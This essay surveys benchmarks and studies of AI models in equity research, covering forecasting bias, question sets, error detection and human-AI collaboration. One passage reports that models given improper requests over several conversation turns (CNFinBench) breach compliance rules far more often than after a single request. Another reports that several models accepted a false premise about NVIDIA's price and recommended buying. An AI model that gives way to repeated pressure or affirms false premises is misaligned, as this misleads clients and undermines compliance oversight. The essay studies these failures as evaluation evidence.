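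In the same study, GPT-4o was given two previous month-end prices and predicted the direction of individual shares correctly 72–76% of the time, even after the cutoff. Nobody forecasts share prices that well, so the result probably comes from a problem with the measurement that testing after the cutoff doesn't fix.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a way to keep the older data and check it for contamination. It fits the regression

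return = β₁ × signal + β₂ × memory + β₃ × (memory × signal) + error

where "signal" is the model's forecast and "memory" estimates how likely the model is to have seen the prompt in training. If β₃ is positive, forecasts work better on remembered items, which is the mark of look-ahead bias. The slides for the study, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, list 91,357 headlines from 2012–2023 and only 7,568 from 2024 for the comparison outside the training period. The method diagnoses the bias but doesn't remove it.

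Some researchers train their own series of models, each only on text up to a certain date. This keeps later outcomes out of the training data, but the training costs money, and the models will normally be weaker than the commercial ones that people want to know about.

In live forecasting, the model answers before anyone knows the outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asks models to estimate economic indicators before their official release. The models can't have memorized the results, and researchers don't have to trust a developer's stated training cutoff. But researchers have to wait for the results, can't rerun a failed experiment and may find that the model is obsolete by the time they have enough data. A one-year earnings forecast takes more than a year to score, longer than most models stay current.

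### FinTradeBench

FinTradeBench combines company accounts with share prices but doesn't test forecasting. Agrawal and colleagues wrote 1,400 questions on NASDAQ-100 companies from 2015 to 2025. Some cover fundamentals such as return on assets, some cover trading signals such as momentum (whether a price has been rising) and volatility, and some need both. One question is whether NVIDIA's pullback in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. The price didn't pull back that month, but three of four leading models accepted the premise and recommended buying.

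Experts wrote the first 150 questions, 50 in each group, and models helped generate the rest. A financial expert checked each of 403 pre-filtered questions and kept 400, which make up the Core400 used for all the main results. A PhD student checked the full set of 1,400 questions only for serious failures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. A human reviewer graded 48 of them blind, and their grades never differed by more than two points. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's average grades.

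| What GPT-5.4-mini received | Fundamentals | Trading signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.20 | 2.06 | 3.08 |
| Filings and raw price history, as relevant | 3.06 | 2.41 | 3.41 |
| Filing passages and all calculated indicators | 4.77 | 4.44 | 4.83 |
| Only the indicators that an expert considered relevant | 4.90 | 4.77 | 4.95 |

The grading procedure changed between the second and third rows, so part of that jump may come from the change in grading. The last two rows are comparable, and the expert's selection of indicators helped all seven models, especially the weaker ones. It raised Llama-4-Scout's overall score from 3.53 to 4.19. Choosing which indicators matter is part of an analyst's job, and the models did it imperfectly even with every indicator already calculated.

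Agrawal and colleagues limited the evidence for each question to what was public at the time, but they acknowledge that models may still have memorized what happened in the period. They also say the benchmark isn't a trading simulator and doesn't measure profit. A model could earn a 5 for a well-argued case for buying a share that then lost half its value.

### Why six good months prove little

Kim and colleagues also used past data to test whether trading on GPT-4's forecasts would be profitable. Buying shares of companies whose earnings it predicted would rise, and betting against those whose earnings it predicted would fall, returned over 12% a year more than the market, company size and valuation would explain. Their data spanned decades, but live tests usually last months, which is too short to show much because share prices are so noisy.

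Suppose a model really can beat the market by 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year, which would be an excellent record for a professional fund. Suppose also that its abnormal return varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 4%, a plausible figure for a small portfolio. Over *n* months, the average has a standard error of 4/√*n*. For a skill of 0.5% to stand two standard errors above zero,

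0.5 = 2 × 4/√*n*, so √*n* = 16 and *n* = 256 months, or about 21 years.

Over six months, luck alone produces a standard deviation of 4% × √6, or about 10%. A model with no skill therefore has a 15% chance of finishing at least 10 points ahead of the market. If six such models compete and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. The winner of a six-month contest will often have an impressive return, but that return isn't enough to show skill.

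Averaging over many predictions reduces noise. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* could detect coefficients as small as 0.03 because it averaged over 24 years of filing days, but the models may have memorized what happened in those years. Earnings forecasts are somewhat easier to test after a model's training cutoff because many companies report at once, but their results aren't independent, since a recession affects most of them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy was 59.0% for 2019 and 54.4% for 2021, so the choice of year can change the score by nearly as much as GPT-4's lead over always answering "rise".

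## Which parts of investment research remain untested?

The tests described so far cover the eight stages of an analyst's work unevenly. The table lists all eight and the step before them. "Directly" means at least one test has models do that stage's work and scores the result. "In part" means the tests cover only a piece of the stage, or their makers do a difficult step for the model.

| Stage | Tested? | Main tests | What the tests leave out |
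|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1: deciding what to ask | No | None | All of it, since the test makers write the questions |
| 1. Finding sources | In part | Finance Agent, BigFinanceBench, FinSearchComp | People, and most private documents |
| 2. Extracting figures | Directly | FinQA, TAT-QA, FinanceBench | Little, for large US companies |
| 3. Adjusting the accounts | In part | Finance Agent, BigFinanceBench, DeepFinance | Adjustments on which analysts disagree |
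| 4. Comparing periods and peers | Directly | SECQUE, Fin-RATE, SEC-QA | Choosing the peers |
| 5. Forecasting | Directly | Studies of earnings and share returns | Large samples from after the models' training |
| 6. Valuing | Directly | Finance Agent v2, FrontierFinance, DeepFinance | Deciding which valuation rules to apply |
| 7. Judging risks and recommending | In part | Deep FinResearch Bench, DeepFinance, GDPval | Answering for the recommendation later |
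| 8. Writing and checking the report | In part | Deep FinResearch Bench, FrontierFinance | Most of the checking |
| 8. Updating it | No | None | Revising an earlier view |

Older data sets don't test choosing questions or updating a view either. Lin and colleagues sort the 42 data sets on one public leaderboard into seven categories, from information extraction to decision-making, and none of the categories is for either task. How much these gaps matter depends on how much analysts and their clients rely on the untested work.

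### What analysts and their clients rely on

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and write research for funds and other investors. For *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015), Brown, Call and colleagues surveyed 365 sell-side analysts and interviewed 18. The analysts considered private communication with a company's management more useful for their forecasts and recommendations than its recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs. Models don't have access to such communication in any of the benchmarks in the table.

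*The activities of buy-side analysts and the determinants of their stock recommendations* (2016) reports a survey of 344 buy-side analysts at 181 firms by the same four researchers. These analysts thought more highly of filings, and found recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs more useful than conference calls or management's earnings guidance, according to IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014). This doesn't conflict with the earlier result on private conversations, because calls and guidance are public. Still, tests built on filings probably fit the buy side's work better than the sell side's.

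Fewer than 3% of the buy-side analysts found sell-side stock recommendations very useful. If that still holds, a test of whether a model's "buy" was right measures something that professional clients hardly use. Clients get other services from the sell side. In *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) describe analysts as trusted advisers who, among other things, arrange meetings between investors and company management. Much of an analyst's daily work is contact with people. Grennan and Michaely (2021) list following the news, briefing colleagues on the sales desk, updating reports, taking part in earnings events, meeting clients and carrying out due diligence.

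The untested part of the job may also be growing. Christ and colleagues summarise a study by Grennan and Michaely, which found that analysts in the industries most open to AI were more likely to leave, especially the accurate ones. Those who stayed moved towards tasks that rely on soft skills.

Clients also now use models for some of their reading. In a survey by the advisory firm Brunswick Group, 54% of institutional investors called AI outputs an important part of their research, according to Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026). Some 46% were more likely to skip earnings calls and read AI summaries instead, and four in ten trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as those written by the sell side. Writing summaries is therefore a weak reason to employ an analyst, but the accuracy of AI summaries is worth testing.

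### Private files, open questions and changes of mind

Of these tests, DeepFinance's data rooms come closest to private documents, but professionals assembled them and put the decision rules in the files. A research firm's own archive is messier. One organisation told Christ and colleagues that it was feeding all its past research reports into an AI system so that analysts could answer clients' questions faster. Outsiders can't test that system without the archive. Several analysts in the same interviews worried about uploading unpublished research to outside tools, so public benchmarks made from real private research are unlikely.

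Choosing the question is harder to score because there is no reference answer. One analyst, before starting to cover a company in an unfamiliar industry, used ChatGPT to find out which factors mattered, who the trade groups were and what data existed. A poor list of factors would damage every later stage of the research. FinTradeBench suggests how much this choice matters, since all seven models did better when an expert chose the relevant indicators for them.

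Fin-RATE comes closest to following a company over several years, but its tracking questions give the model all the years at once, so it has no earlier opinion to keep or change. The analyst covering the invented Dunmore Pumps moved from buy to hold after a weak first quarter. A test of this would give the model its own earlier report and the new 10-Q, then check that it changed only what the news affected. A model that started from scratch might reach the same $21.60 a share, but a client would want to know what had changed since the last report.

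Haque and colleagues checked recommendations by counting how often the share later moved in the recommended direction, excluding "hold" recommendations.

| Share of buy and sell calls that were right | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's professionals | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| OpenAI's agent | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemini | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| Grok | 51.4% | 61.8% |

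After six months, all four agents were ahead of the professionals. But the percentages are consistent with samples of only about 20 to 40 calls each, and the shares of 25 companies tend to move together over the same few months. US share prices also rose strongly for most of that period, which helps anyone who mostly recommends buying. The professionals forecast revenue more accurately, with an average error of 10.6% against 18.7% for the best agent.

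This measures whether a recommendation was right, but not how its author responded if it was wrong. A human analyst who gets it wrong loses reputation, and clients can call to demand an explanation. Christ and colleagues cite the consequences of a bad recommendation as a reason for caution about AI, and 55% of the 190 sell-side analysts they surveyed were concerned about accuracy or bias.

### Checking documents

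FinED-Bench, mentioned earlier for its comparison of finance-tuned and general models, does test whether a model can find errors in a document. The benchmark, described in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, has 973 Chinese financial documents published after February 2025, including research reports, insurance contracts and prospectuses. GPT-4o planted errors of 15 types, and five experts removed the unsuitable ones, leaving 4,123. Some are obvious, such as the date April 31. Others require comparing distant passages, as when the text gives passenger growth as 10.9% and a later table shows 5.7%. The model has to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

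| F1 score | General knowledge errors | Financial knowledge errors | Reasoning errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 47.4 | 38.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.4 | 41.1 | 29.1 | 43.2 |
| Two finance students | 70.2 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 63.6 |

The two second-year students reviewed a sample of 100 documents. On reasoning errors, 85% of their flags were correct, but they found only 44% of the errors. GPT-4o found 57%, but only 28% of its flags were correct. It once marked "2025" as an impossible date. On calculation errors, which an analyst would want to catch, GPT-4o's F1 was 9.2 and no model scored above 19.4.

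These runs date from May 2025, and current models would probably do better. On a 56-document English version, GPT-5 scored 53.4 and Qwen3-14B scored 44.5. Fine-tuning on similar planted errors raised Qwen3-14B's score on the Chinese set from 43.2 to 53.9.

The experts also deleted any error that a reader couldn't detect from the document itself, though such errors matter a good deal in investment research. Suppose Dunmore's management summary adds back the yearly repairs and uses the resulting $24 million consistently. Nothing in the document contradicts that figure, so FinED-Bench would not include this error. An analyst would catch it by knowing that pumps need repairing every year.

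### Holding to the rules under pressure

Being accountable for research includes following the rules when someone wants an exception. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces CNFinBench, a benchmark of 29 tasks for the Chinese financial industry. Three of the tasks consist of conversations, 321 in total, in which another model makes improper requests over four turns. A reply loses points for each breach, and more for a serious one.

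The 22 models, from 2025 or earlier, mostly did well when an improper request came only once. GPT-5 scored 98.8 out of 100 on internal security and 99.9 on application security, but 49.0 and 15.0 in multi-turn conversations on the same subjects. The two kinds of task have different scoring rules, so the drop is only a rough measure. The violations within the conversations are better evidence, since their average number nearly tripled between the first turn and the second. On one task, judges also scored the models higher for correct compliance terminology (3.24) than for matching what the policy requires (2.86).

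Ding and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens, which probably explains some implausibly low scores, such as GLM-4.5's 1.7 on detecting payment fraud. The conversations also don't focus on the usual pressures on an analyst, such as a colleague in investment banking who wants a client's rating raised, or a company that hints it will stop taking the analyst's calls. For investment research, the important finding is that one refusal is little evidence of how a model will respond to the fourth request.

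### People working with AI

Most professional research will involve both a person and a model for some time, so it matters whether the person does better with the model than without it. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is often cited on this question. It describes a machine-learning model, trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, that beat most analysts. The model did best where information was plentiful and transparent, while analysts did best where institutional knowledge was crucial, such as with companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets.

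When the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs, the combination beat 57.8% of those forecasts, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the model's own, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2024). This is good evidence that analysts have information the model lacks. But a program produced the combined forecasts, and no analyst in the study saw the model's output, so the study can't show whether analysts would have used it well.

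*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) comes closer to observing real use. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform at no extra cost to subscribers. The paper compares reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other platforms, before and after that date, using 46,853 pairs of reports and companies from 2022 to 2024. After the change, FactSet reports drew on 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. More of them came out within three days of an earnings announcement.

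Their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, had small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. A statistical model given the same information showed no such decline, so the busy analysts probably had good information but couldn't sort through it all. Xue and colleagues found no similar shift in reports that cited Bloomberg or two other vendors.

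The study was observational, and the researchers could see only that a report cited FactSet, not whether its author had used the assistant. Analysts could also choose when to switch platforms. Other research suggests the opposite. Christ and colleagues describe a study of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT in 2023, in which analysts who had been using it made less accurate earnings forecasts during the ban. In another study, brokerages that hired more people with AI expertise made more accurate forecasts, and analysts with weaker records gained most. The studies covered different tools and different people, which is probably enough to explain the disagreement.

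None of these studies compared tools with different benchmark scores, so they can't show whether a higher-ranked model makes a more useful assistant. The FactSet result gives some reason to doubt that rank alone would predict usefulness. An agent that finds more sources would score higher on most of the tests in the table, but the extra sources may hinder an analyst with six companies reporting on the same day.

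### Countries and languages

Even the stages that benchmarks test directly are well covered only for large US companies. FinQA, SEC-QA and FinanceBench all draw mainly on these companies, and Haque and colleagues sampled only S&P 500 companies in three sectors. Miola and colleagues criticise earlier question sets for centring on US filings and single institutions. Their own set combines 120 annual reports with 89 of the capital and risk reports that banking rules require. These documents average about 198,000 words, longer than DocFinQA's filings, but all come from large banks.

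Results on US filings may not carry over to companies elsewhere, partly because accounting rules differ. Most countries outside the US use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Under IFRS, a retailer records most of its shop rent as depreciation and interest, so its EBITDA is higher than under US rules, which usually keep the rent in operating expenses. A model that compares a French retailer with an American one has to account for this difference, and a test made only from 10-Ks can't measure whether it does.

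Chinese is the best-covered language after English, with FinED-Bench, CNFinBench, most of FinInteract's questions and nearly half of FinSearchComp's. Skill in one market may not transfer to another, since the best models did far worse on FinSearchComp's Greater China investigations than on its global ones. Small companies are also poorly covered in every language. They have fewer analysts and less press coverage, so a model's help could be more useful there, and the model is less likely to get by on memorized facts when it reads a filing poorly.

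### The case for narrow tests

Still, a test can be useful without covering the whole job. Christ and colleagues cite an estimate by Citi that analysts spend 30–40% of their time manually collecting and analysing company and industry research. Junior analysts probably spend more. Citi estimated that AI could save up to a quarter of that 30–40%, or at most 7.5–10% of the working week.

Analysts also use AI mainly for the work that the narrow tests cover. Of the 190 in the survey, 56 used it to summarise text and 37 to collect data, compared with 11 who used it to develop a forecasting model and 6 for stock recommendations. Overall use was light, averaging 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal), and about 58% used AI at least "a little". (Xue and colleagues misreport the 58% as the share reluctant to use it.) The survey predates the current models, and use has probably grown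 since.

Analysts can spend the time they save on routine work on the untested parts of the job. In another study that Christ and colleagues summarise, analysts at investment firms that had automated the collection of filings attended more earnings calls, read more of each company's old filings and turned to more complex companies.

A score on a narrow task is also easier to convert into hours of work than a rubric percentage. Suppose a junior analyst has to copy 200 figures into a spreadsheet and takes a minute over each, for a total of 200 minutes. If a tool extracts the figures instead, the analyst spends 20 seconds checking each one against the filing and another minute redoing each wrong one. The job then takes about 77 minutes if the tool is right 95% of the time. At 80%, it takes about 107 minutes, still only slightly more than half the original time.

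The arithmetic depends on the analyst checking every figure. If nobody checks, even the better tool puts ten wrong numbers into the forecast. Checking also takes up most of the remaining time, so a tool that cut each check to 10 seconds by linking the figure to its page would save another 33 minutes. That is slightly more than raising accuracy from 80% to 95% saves.
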